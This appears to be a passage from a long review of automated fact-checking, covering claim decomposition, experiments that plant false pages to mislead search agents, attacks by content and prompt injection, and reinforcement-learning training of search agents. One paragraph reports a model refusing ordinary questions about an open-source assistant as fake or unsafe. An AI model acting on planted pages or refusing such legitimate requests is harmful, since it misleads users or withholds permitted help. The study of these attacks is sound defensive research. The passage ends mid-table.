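The same text can get different scores depending on how a program splits it into claims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, give the example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so two of the four details are wrong. The table shows the scores for three of the paper's splits and for another split that adds trivial claims.

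| Atomic claims | Supported | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| French; mathematician; philosopher; food critic | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The same four, plus "Babbage was a person" and "Babbage existed" | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Real systems produce trivial claims too. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's method extracted "3.2 is a number", and split a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." VeriScore is designed to extract only verifiable claims. Three raters judged which method's lists had the most verifiable content and preferred VeriScore's to SAFE's 93% of the time, but this doesn't show that VeriScore's verdicts are more accurate.

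Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on the same biographies, written by 12 models about 500 people, and got different FActScores from each. They prefer the method that produces the most claims faithful to the original sentence. Their own method averaged 42.3 such claims per biography, compared with 20.0 for a method from an earlier dataset. However, repeating a fact in slightly different words also raises this count. There may be no single correct split, since in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

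Splitting a sentence into parts can also remove its main point. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A program could confirm that Johnson was impeached and that impeachment is meant for serious misconduct without checking whether his impeachment set that precedent.

Adding context back helps, but too much of it turns an atomic claim into a compound one again. Gunjal and Durrett's *Molecular Facts* (2024) therefore proposes claims that stand alone with as little added information as possible. Claimify, a 2025 Microsoft system, extracts a claim only when it has high confidence in its interpretation of the original sentence.

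Errors also accumulate. If a claim has five parts, and the verifier judges each with 95% accuracy and independent errors, the chance that it judges all five correctly is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

With ten parts, the chance of judging every part correctly falls to 60%. Under the strict rule that every part must pass, a true five-part claim passes only 77% of the time. A claim with one false part fails about 96% of the time, because it passes only if the verifier misses the false part and gets the other four right (0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.04). Splitting under this rule makes a system more likely to reject claims, whether true or false. That bias lowers accuracy only slightly on a benchmark such as AVeriTeC, where most claims are false.

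In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. If one misleading page supplies the evidence for all five parts, the verifier will tend to get them all wrong. When errors are correlated like this, a true claim passes more than 77% of the time, but five agreeing judgements are weaker evidence than they would be if the errors were independent.

### When splitting helps

Hu and colleagues tested how these problems affect verdicts. They gave several verifiers the same texts, both whole and split into parts. The texts included 382 single claims from Wikipedia and 184 longer answers by ChatGPT. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Random guessing would score about 50%.

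| Texts and verifier | Whole | FActScore's split | VeriScore's split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

They conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. The evidence for harm is more convincing, because gains of about two points on so few texts could be due to chance, and AlignScore did little better than guessing with or without splitting. Replacing it with MiniCheck raised accuracy on the Wikipedia claims by 25 points, far more than any split did.

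*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced that verifier, also found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for specialised checkers. Splitting made checking two to four times as expensive, and the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

Text length also matters. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues joined sentences from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, then had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. The table gives F1 scores for some combinations of text length and number of parts.

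| Length of text | Not split | 2 parts | 6 parts | 9 parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 sentence | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 6 sentences | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 9 sentences | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only did harm. Splitting longer texts into a moderate number of parts helped, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4o split them too finely.

Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A verifier is more accurate on simple claims, but each split and each extra search adds mistakes. Splitting improves the result when

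A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the verifier's accuracy, e is the error from a single search, and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches. As an invented example, let e be 5% and E be 15%. A weak verifier that is 60% accurate on whole claims and 80% on parts improves from 57% to 68%. A strong one that is 85% accurate on whole claims and 90% on parts falls from 81% to 77%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the errors separately, so the formula can't say in advance which side of the line a particular system will be on.

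Hu and colleagues had a model check the split of the ChatGPT answers for mistakes and revise it, which raised accuracy with FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%. Most of that gain recovered accuracy lost by splitting, since GPT-4o mini had scored 65.3% on the unsplit answers.

### Learning how finely to split

A fixed rule for splitting claims may not suit every verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that confidence was highest on claims containing one fact for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with retrieved evidence, and on claims containing four facts for a smaller model trained for the task.

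A small program trained with reinforcement learning decided, claim by claim, whether to split further. The resulting claims had no reference verdicts, so the program was rewarded when splitting made the verifier more confident, measured by the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". On claims of two or four facts, confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with fixed methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. On claims from Perplexity, an AI search engine, accuracy also rose by an average of 0.12.

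On ChatGPT's claims, though, the verifier became more confident, which the training had rewarded, but not more accurate. On four-fact claims with retrieved evidence, its accuracy was 65% with the learned splits and between 81% and 89% with the fixed methods.

### Results from late 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments don't support splitting as a general rule either. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions led the model towards details that weren't central to the claim. Letting the model try several lines of reasoning on the whole claim already covered the claim's different aspects. Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reported a recurring failure in which a compound claim was left whole and accepted on evidence for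 only part of it.

The most informative of these experiments tests whether each part of a claim needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) used 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. Annotators marked which passages of news articles were relevant to each part and whether the part was true. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the full claims from different combinations of this material.

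| What the model received | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with matched evidence and correct verdicts | 0.627 |
| Parts with matched evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Parts with matched evidence and the model's own verdicts | 0.596 |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated and the model's own verdicts | 0.434 |

The score clearly improved when the model had both hand-matched evidence and the correct verdict on every part, which no working system would have. Matched evidence without verdicts did not raise the score. The setup in the last row is closest to what an ordinary system can do, and it scored far below the unsplit claim. The rows that use the model's own verdicts appear to come from a smaller test set, so comparisons with them are rough. On MMM-Fact, a separate benchmark covering many subjects, giving the model the parts without matched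 evidence or verdicts lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a verifier should leave a part undecided if the evidence is unclear, because a wrong verdict on one part can distort the final judgement. A second model that often left parts undecided was much worse than Qwen at labelling parts, yet its labels led to similar verdicts on the full claims when the evidence was matched. Its results varied a lot between runs, so they support the idea only weakly.

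Splitting is therefore most likely to improve a verdict when the text is several sentences long, its facts are fairly separate and the system can find evidence for each one. For a single sentence, a capable verifier should usually judge the whole claim. The best models available in late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in these experiments and probably gain even less from splitting short claims. Even when splitting doesn't improve the verdict, it can show a reader which part of an answer is wrong.

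### What fact-checkers do differently

In-house checkers verify every line of an article, but fact-checkers who examine a public claim usually start with the part that matters most. A program that weights every part equally can't prioritize this way, though it could use importance weights like those in the DRAGUN rubrics.

Fact-checkers also separate meanings that a sentence's grammar doesn't distinguish. A splitting program would probably leave "Masks don't work" whole because it contains only one statement, but FactCheck.org separated the claims about masks, mask programmes and mandates. The speaker might mean any of these, and finding one false would not refute the others.

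The hardest cases are claims whose parts are all true but which imply something false. One example is "Cochrane reviewed 78 trials and could not show that mask programmes slow the spread of respiratory viruses." The review did cover 78 trials, and its result on mask programmes was inconclusive, so a decompose-then-verify system could score the sentence at 100%. But most readers would think that 78 trials had tested mask programmes, when only about a dozen had compared a mask programme with no programme.

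*The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses part of this problem by checking whether the evidence for each fragment supports the full claim. It does not solve cases where the evidence supports the claim as worded but missing context changes what the claim implies. For the Cochrane sentence, the system would have to check how many of the 78 trials tested masks.

The ClaimDecomp dataset, built from PolitiFact's fact-checks, includes implied questions of this kind as well as literal ones. As Akhter and colleagues point out, its creators had the journalists' explanations available when they wrote the implied questions. The creators therefore already knew what the claim had left out, whereas a model checking a new claim would have to work that out.

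## Experiments that plant a false page among true ones

An agent can split a claim well and still reach the wrong verdict if its evidence comes from a misleading page. On the open web, it is hard to tell whether the agent found nothing better, misread what it found, or answered from memory. Several research groups have therefore built closed collections of documents in which they know what is true. An agent answers a question using the true documents, then answers it again after the researchers add one false document. Nothing else changes, so a consistent fall in accuracy must come from the added document. Many of these experiments use invented companies, laws and agencies so that models can't know the answers from training.

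This design also helps separate ability from habit. An agent that answered correctly before the false page appeared was able to find and use the true evidence.

### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

The simplest version leaves out searching and puts the documents straight into the prompt. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, had GPT-4o write about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy tracts. They labelled the documents with their supposed sources, mixed in irrelevant web pages, and told the models to disregard anything untrustworthy. There were three tasks:

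- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only one document answers the question, and it is worthless. The model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** An encyclopedia article gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, for example, while a character in a piece of fan fiction recalls $9.5 billion. The model should give the encyclopedia's figure.
- **Filtering.** The model writes a summary from a good source and a bad one, and should leave out the fact that appears only in the bad one.

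The table shows how often four models failed when the bad source was fan fiction and the good source, if any, was *Britannica*.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring a dubious source | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Resolving a contradiction | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Filtering | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

All the models could identify the better sources when asked, but they did not consistently use those judgments in their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two articles that gave different colours for Colin Powell's shirt, explained that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still answered that it didn't know the colour. In another case, it noted that it should not rely on a piece of fan fiction, then wrote a summary naming a grant programme mentioned only in that story.

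Ahdritz and Kleiman report that this gap is smaller in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table supports this mainly for contradictions. o3 nearly always repeated a lone bad source, and it included fan fiction in its summaries more often than GPT-4o did. Reasoning seems to have helped most when a better answer was available. The models also failed after an explicit warning, so a reminder alone was not enough.

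### One false result at the top of the list

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) let agents search. They used GPT-5 to generate four small internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions about them. To remove questions that a model could guess, they asked GPT-5 each one four times without search and dropped those it got right at least twice. Each model then tried each of the remaining 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article at the top of its first search.

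One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article calls this figure "widely misreported", cites a made-up study and puts the penalty at $8.7 million. An agent could find the true articles just below the false one in the same list of results.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. The models barely searched more than before. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls (searches and page reads) per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, although it was allowed up to 100 rounds. GPT-4o answered the penalty question after one search and one article, and reported 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

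The exact scores should be treated with some caution. Even without the false article, o4-mini got only 0.3% of the questions right, so the set-up may not have suited every model.

People did much better on the same search interface, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The test used only 50 questions, all from one of the four worlds, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. A score of 93% isn't possible on 50 right-or-wrong answers (46 correct would be 92% and 47 would be 94%), so some detail of the counting is missing. Participants also seem to have answered each question under both conditions, with other questions in between, so some may have remembered an answer from the version without the false article. Even so, if the true result was 47 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 98%, far above any of the models. The result is good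 evidence that the questions were answerable, which is all Shah and Ozgur use it to show.

The people had instructions to treat every source as potentially unreliable. The models' prompt included similar instructions to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible.

### A summary that contradicts the records

In the Synthetic Web example, several true articles stated the answer. *DRNoise* (2026) makes the true answer harder to reach because no true document states it. In one task, the agent must identify which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. One document matches vendor codes to names, and others give certificate expiry dates and scheduled and actual arrival times. Together, these show that the answer is Brindle Components. A second chain of records, based on payment accounts and gate times, leads to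 the same answer. The false document is a short trade-press review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

The researchers hand-wrote 100 tasks of ten kinds, including rankings, cost totals and yes-or-no questions. Each task has 16 or 17 true records on average, mixed into a large shared collection of other documents. Every model attempted each task three times with the false document and three times without it.

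| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Drop in points | Switched to the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |

The last column gives the share of tasks on which the model gave the planted answer, counting only tasks it had solved without the false page. This rules out the possibility that the extra page merely made the models more error-prone. The accuracy of a fifth model, Qwen3-32B, fell only from 13.0% to 5.7%, because it had solved few tasks to begin with. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell in a different agent program, MiroFlow, from 70% to 22%.

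GPT-5.4 seems to have stopped searching early when it found the false page. It averaged 7.1 searches per task without the page and 4.5 with it. In all 100 runs with the false page, the model also retrieved at least one true record, but it retrieved a complete chain of records in only 16, compared with 45 without the page. It didn't always need a complete chain, since it solved 81 tasks without the false page, but it clearly collected less evidence with the false page present.

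### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent can give the planted answer because it never found the evidence against it, or because it found the evidence and ignored it. *DRNoise* expresses this as an equation:

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the planted answer, and r is the probability that it retrieves evidence refuting that answer before it stops searching. The agent gives the planted answer with probability δ₀ if it hasn't retrieved such evidence and δ₁ if it has.

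The researchers did not estimate these quantities for the models, so the numbers below are invented.

| | r | δ₀ | δ₁ | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| The agent finds a refutation twice as often | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| The agent ignores refutations half as often | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Better searching and better use of evidence both help, but neither is enough alone. An agent that finds a refutation every time (r = 1) still gives the planted answer half the time if δ₁ is 0.50.

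Stopping early does so much damage because the risk compounds with each search. Suppose an agent needs four more searches to refute the false page, and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one. It completes all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it repeats the page's false claim whenever it stops early, it will be wrong 59% of the time, even if it never ignores a refutation. A larger search allowance wouldn't help, because the agent stops before reaching the limit.

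Both kinds of failure occurred in three runs that the researchers chose to read closely. In one, GPT-5.4 stopped after two searches, although the records it had were not enough to answer the question. In another, the question required a branch whose battery was online. A record showed that the planted branch's battery was under maintenance, but the model gave that branch as its answer anyway. In the third, the model searched nine times, compared with five without the false page. It twice retrieved a record of a late delivery by the planted supplier, and it also found enough evidence to identify the right supplier, but it still named the wrong one. Three hand-picked runs can't show how common each failure is.

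### Reminders, instructions and evidence supplied directly

The researchers then tried changes meant to get GPT-5.4 to check its answers. They compared each change with a single run in which the model had solved 81 tasks without the false page and 12 with it.

| Condition, with the false page present | Correct out of 100 | Switched to the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra help | 12 | 84.0% |
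| General instruction to verify the answer and keep searching | 28 | 69.1% |
| Warning that summaries may be wrong, with advice to check them against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite two independent records | 64 | 21.0% |
| A true report replaces one chain of records | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied in the prompt | 91 | 8.0% |

GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks when the prompt contained every record and no false page. Supplying every record makes r equal to 1 in the equation, so the eight planted answers in the last row suggest that δ₁ is about 0.08 when the model has all the evidence at once. It is probably higher when the evidence arrives piece by piece during a search.

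These results suggest that GPT-5.4's errors came more from habit than from a lack of ability. It could find and combine the records when nothing distracted it, and it could usually reject the false page when it had all the records. At least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it switched to the planted answer must be among the 91 it solved in the last row (68 + 91 − 100 = 59). So on most of the tasks where it was misled, it could have reconciled the evidence but didn't collect it or didn't use it.

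The general instruction is the closest to what an ordinary user might write, but most of the problem remained when the model was given it. The two more specific instructions raised accuracy much further, but they warned the model about summaries, the kind of document the researchers had planted. A user who didn't know what was false couldn't give such a precise warning. Supplying all the records also means the model doesn't have to decide what to look for, which Zhang considered the harder part of investigating an article.

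Believing a page that directly answers the question is also often sensible. Most trade reviews that name a reliable supplier are presumably accurate, but every planted summary in this benchmark is false. An agent that rejected all summaries would do very well on the benchmark but badly in an office where summaries were usually right.

### What makes a false page convincing

Longer research tasks give an agent more chances both to notice a mistake and to build on it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which plan an investigation, search repeatedly and write a long report. Their system, MisKnow-Agent, wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. For a question about modelling catalysts, for example, the documents described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program and included the claim that 92% of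 research groups had adopted it.

Without the planted documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusions. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion as their own, across six combinations of two agent programs and three models. Reports that only mentioned or disputed the conclusion did not count as endorsing it.

The same models could spot these false documents when checking was their whole task. Before the experiment, five models with web search, including the three that later ran the agents, examined each document, and the researchers kept only those that all five called misleading. Because of this selection, the perfect detection rate doesn't measure how often the models would spot a false document in general. The comparison with the agents also isn't quite even, because the agents searched a collection that contained the false documents.

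The appearance of the source made a moderate difference, but the models often believed even weak sources. When the documents looked like research papers, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 37.5% for social-media posts. *DRNoise* also found that GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer less often when it came from an anonymous, hedged forum post (54.3%) than when it came from a trade review (84.0%). An official audit report (82.7%) was no more persuasive than the trade review.

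Zhu and colleagues found that the position of false documents in the search results barely affected adoption rates, which were 66.2% when the documents were at the front of the list and 64.5% when they were at the back. Shah and Ozgur suggest that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they tested no other position, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the article. Timing mattered much more. Adoption was 85.5% when the false documents first appeared in the last search before the agent wrote its report, and 40.5% when they appeared in the first search. Later evidence may compete with documents that arrive early.

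The experiments gave different results on whether several false pages are worse than one. In Zhu and colleagues' main tests, adding documents raised adoption only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found a large effect when they replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 39% of cases with one false source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference, so the model was responding to apparent agreement between different publishers. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product that Zhu and colleagues also tested, showed a similar rise, from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

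The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues tried was a chain of citations, in which a review cited an official-looking page and a forum post cited both. It succeeded in 37.2% of cases on average, compared with 24.8% for pages that agreed without citing one another and 14.2% for a single page with forged authority. The corroboration in the chain is false because all three pages trace back to a single source.

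### Why the failure rates differ so widely

Chen and colleagues found much lower failure rates than the other experiments did. Across 13 models, the attacks succeeded in 13.4% of cases on average, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. They succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini only 0.8% of the time, whereas in *DRNoise* the larger GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on about 80% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most resistant of the four strong models in *DRNoise* but the second most vulnerable of the 13 that Chen and colleagues tested.

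The questions probably account for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues asked for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Training data covers many real options in these areas, so a model can recommend one of them instead of an unfamiliar brand. In the supplier task, Brindle Components and Orison Fabrication are equally unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, which they take as a sign that it relied on its training data.

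A smaller test supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues asked models which add-on, or "skill", to install for three agent systems, including OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. They planted three sources that all recommended a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases and the newer GPT-5.5 in 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A model can therefore seem very resistant to false pages on familiar subjects but accept nearly all of them on a new one.

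Claude's caution also led it to refuse legitimate requests. In ten questions about OpenClaw with no false pages, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. Claude would still get a perfect score here if the experiment counted only accepted falsehoods.

### When most of the evidence is poor

Planting a single false page tests whether an agent notices a conflict, but some searches return almost no reliable pages. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a program that writes one new document for each query. They controlled the share of documents that looked trustworthy, the share that were relevant and the share that were factually correct, setting each to 0%, 50% or 100% while keeping the other two at 100%. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from each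 of two benchmarks.

An agent that can't find good evidence should say so, but ordinary accuracy gives no credit for that. Rousseau and colleagues therefore calculate the reliability of the documents as

ρ = T × R × F

where T, R and F are the shares of trustworthy-looking, relevant and factual documents. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. An agent that declines to answer, or that keeps searching until it reaches its limit, scores 1 − ρ. Declining therefore earns nothing when all the documents are good, 0.5 when half of them are false, and full marks when they all are.

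By this measure, GPT-5-nano at medium reasoning effort scored 0.83 with fully reliable documents and 0.84 in the worst conditions. Its share of correct answers fell from 83% to 41%, but it mostly declined or kept searching when it couldn't answer. Search-R1, a smaller open model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct final answers, fell from 0.80 to 0.37 because it usually answered anyway. When every document was irrelevant, 79.2% of its answers were wrong. Rousseau and colleagues blame narrow training rewards, though the systems also differ in size and underlying model.

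Search-R1 was also right about 80% of the time whether or not its sources looked trustworthy. The untrustworthy-looking documents in that test contained correct facts, so the model ignored warning signs and still got the right answer by believing them. This makes the result less damning than it seems.

Some correct answers came from memory, which can look like resistance to false evidence. On the easier benchmark, GPT-5-mini at medium effort got 60% right even when every document was false. On the harder benchmark, whose questions models can seldom answer without search, scores in the same condition were close to zero.

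Average computing cost nearly doubled as the documents got worse, partly because some agents kept searching. Searches in *DRNoise* were shorter, but the situations differ. An irrelevant page leaves the question open, while a false page that states an answer gives the agent a reason to stop. SpiqaDR, a small agent built for scientific literature, declined to answer 38.0% of the time when the documents were irrelevant, but only 15.2% when they were relevant and false.

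### Artificial pages and plain prompts

Language models wrote most of the false pages in these experiments. Such pages may be more uniform than real ones, but they aren't necessarily more deceptive. When Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted contradictory details into 413 pairs of real news articles, GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on artificial documents. One possible reason is that real news sites, reliable or not, resemble one another more than an encyclopedia resembles fan fiction.

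Closed collections also limit the kinds of checking an agent can do. A fact-checker who doubted the review of Orison Fabrication would look up its publisher, *ProcurementPulse*, but the publication is fictional, so there is nothing to find. *DRNoise* can test whether an agent compares a claim with other evidence, but not whether it reads laterally.

Most of the agents had a short prompt and one or two simple tools, whereas commercial products may add instructions, filters or separate checking steps. These additions don't reliably help. When Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw's standard set-up, attacks succeeded less often on two of them, but the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 31.4% to 34.1%. Zhu and colleagues' test of Gemini Deep Research is closer to real use, but they had to supply the false documents as local files. The system may trust files that seem to come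 from its user more than pages it finds itself.

The models range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 (which appears only in the small test of agent skills), so the exact failure rates are out of date. But more capable models won't necessarily resist false pages better. Zhu and colleagues ran their agents on three models, and the one that ranked second of the three on a general index of ability adopted the fewest false conclusions in both agent programs.

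### Having agents fact-check what they read

Schlichtkrull treats these failures as a security problem and calls deliberate attempts to cause them *attacks by content*. The better-known danger is *prompt injection*, in which a web page contains a hidden command, such as an order to transfer money. An attack by content needs no command. For example, a website can advertise a 90% refund of the ticket price after three days to an agent looking for cheap flights. Buying there is a good decision if the claim is true, but wastes the user's money if it is false. Software that looks for hidden commands can't detect a false claim, because a true one would have the same wording.

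Schlichtkrull argues that an agent should fact-check what it reads rather than be made harder to persuade, because it has to change its mind when it finds good evidence. Since each check adds time and computing, the agent would check only the claims that matter enough. For those, it would look for other evidence (including existing fact-checks), investigate the source, decide what to believe, and explain the decision to the user.

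The experiments support the diagnosis, but simple remedies have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues gave three models a security prompt about examining sources and cross-checking claims. The prompt cut the attack success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to Schlichtkrull's proposal by having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Without any defence, between 60% and 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Instructing the first agent to verify evidence during the research reduced the rate to between 37% and 57%, and checking the report afterwards reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two of the models, lowering the rate to 15% for one of them. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate with both was 62%, worse than with either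 alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checking agent, which searched the same collection as the first agent, sometimes found the planted documents again and took them as confirmation.

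## Training models to search for evidence and reach a verdict

Prompts and checking agents gave only patchy protection against false pages. Training might instead turn checking into a habit that needs no reminder.

### Learning from people who browse

An early approach was to have a model copy people. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling, finding a phrase and quoting a passage. Contractors used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, nearly all for questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers fine-tuned the model to issue the same commands as the contractors. They then had people choose the better of two answers in about 21,500 comparisons, and used most of these to train a reward model.

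In the best version, the largest model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. People preferred these answers to the contractors' own in 56% of comparisons, and to those of a model trained only by imitation in 68%.

The raters who compared answers could see the passages the model had quoted, so they did not have to research each question themselves. But because the model had chosen the quotations, the raters were reading vertically and could not see what it had left out. Their instructions asked for trustworthy references, but each reference showed only a page title, a domain name and an extract. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) was also trained on human preferences between answers with quoted evidence.

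### Reinforcement learning with a search tool

Later systems replaced human ratings with checks against reference answers. In Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues released in 2025, the model writes search queries while reasoning, reads the results and continues. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Search-R1 searches a fixed collection of documents and earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the reference.

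Search-R1 and many similar systems can use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. Suppose three of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other five earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so:

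- each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.3
- each wrong attempt scores (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.8

Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct attempts, including their search queries, and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, it would have scored about +2.6, so rare successes have a large effect on training.

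A lucky guess made without any search would also score +1.3. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. This happens often when a weak model tries hard questions and only perfect answers earn a reward.

Jayadas and colleagues tested different rewards on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They compared the exact-match reward with two that gave partial credit for overlapping words, training three times with each. The exact-match reward did worst every time, even when the models were scored on exact matches. The best run raised the share of exact matches from 9.2% to 35.2%, but they picked the best checkpoint using the test questions, so the 35.2% is probably a little high. However, they cite an experiment on larger models in which a word-overlap reward did worse than exact match because the model stopped giving final answers.

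### Rewarding the evidence as well as the verdict

For fact-checking, the reward can also cover the evidence. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2. The model writes a plan, runs up to three searches, reasons about the results, and ends with a verdict and a list of the passages it relied on. Its reward is

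R = w × V + E + F

- V, for the verdict, is 2 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.
- E, for the evidence, is the number of passages that appear in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either.
- F, for the format, is 1 if the model followed the required layout and 0 otherwise.
- w, the validity weight, is 1 if the model cited all the reference passages, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise. If the correct verdict is "not enough information", w is always 1, since such claims often have no clear evidence to cite.

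The table shows the rewards for some invented attempts at refuting a false claim that has three reference passages.

| Attempt | w × V | E | F | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdict, exactly the three passages | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Right verdict, two of the passages and an irrelevant one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong verdict, exactly the three passages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right verdict, none of the passages | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

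A lucky guess now scores lower than a wrong verdict reached from the right passages. But because of the exception for "not enough information", a model that gives this verdict without searching still gets 3 points whenever it happens to be right, while an unsupported "refuted" verdict never gets more than 1.

The training claims came from FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, two collections based on Wikipedia. To remove mislabelled and ambiguous claims that might disrupt training, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o each claim with its evidence and kept only the claims, about 70%, for which it got both the verdict and the passages exactly right. But ambiguous claims are a large part of a professional fact-checker's work. One problem case they include is "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation", although the law bans only secret recordings of private conversations.

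The next table shows the share of claims for which a model got both the verdict and the evidence right. The last three datasets were not used in training.

| Model | FEVEROUS | EX-FEVER | FEVER | SciFact | HOVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
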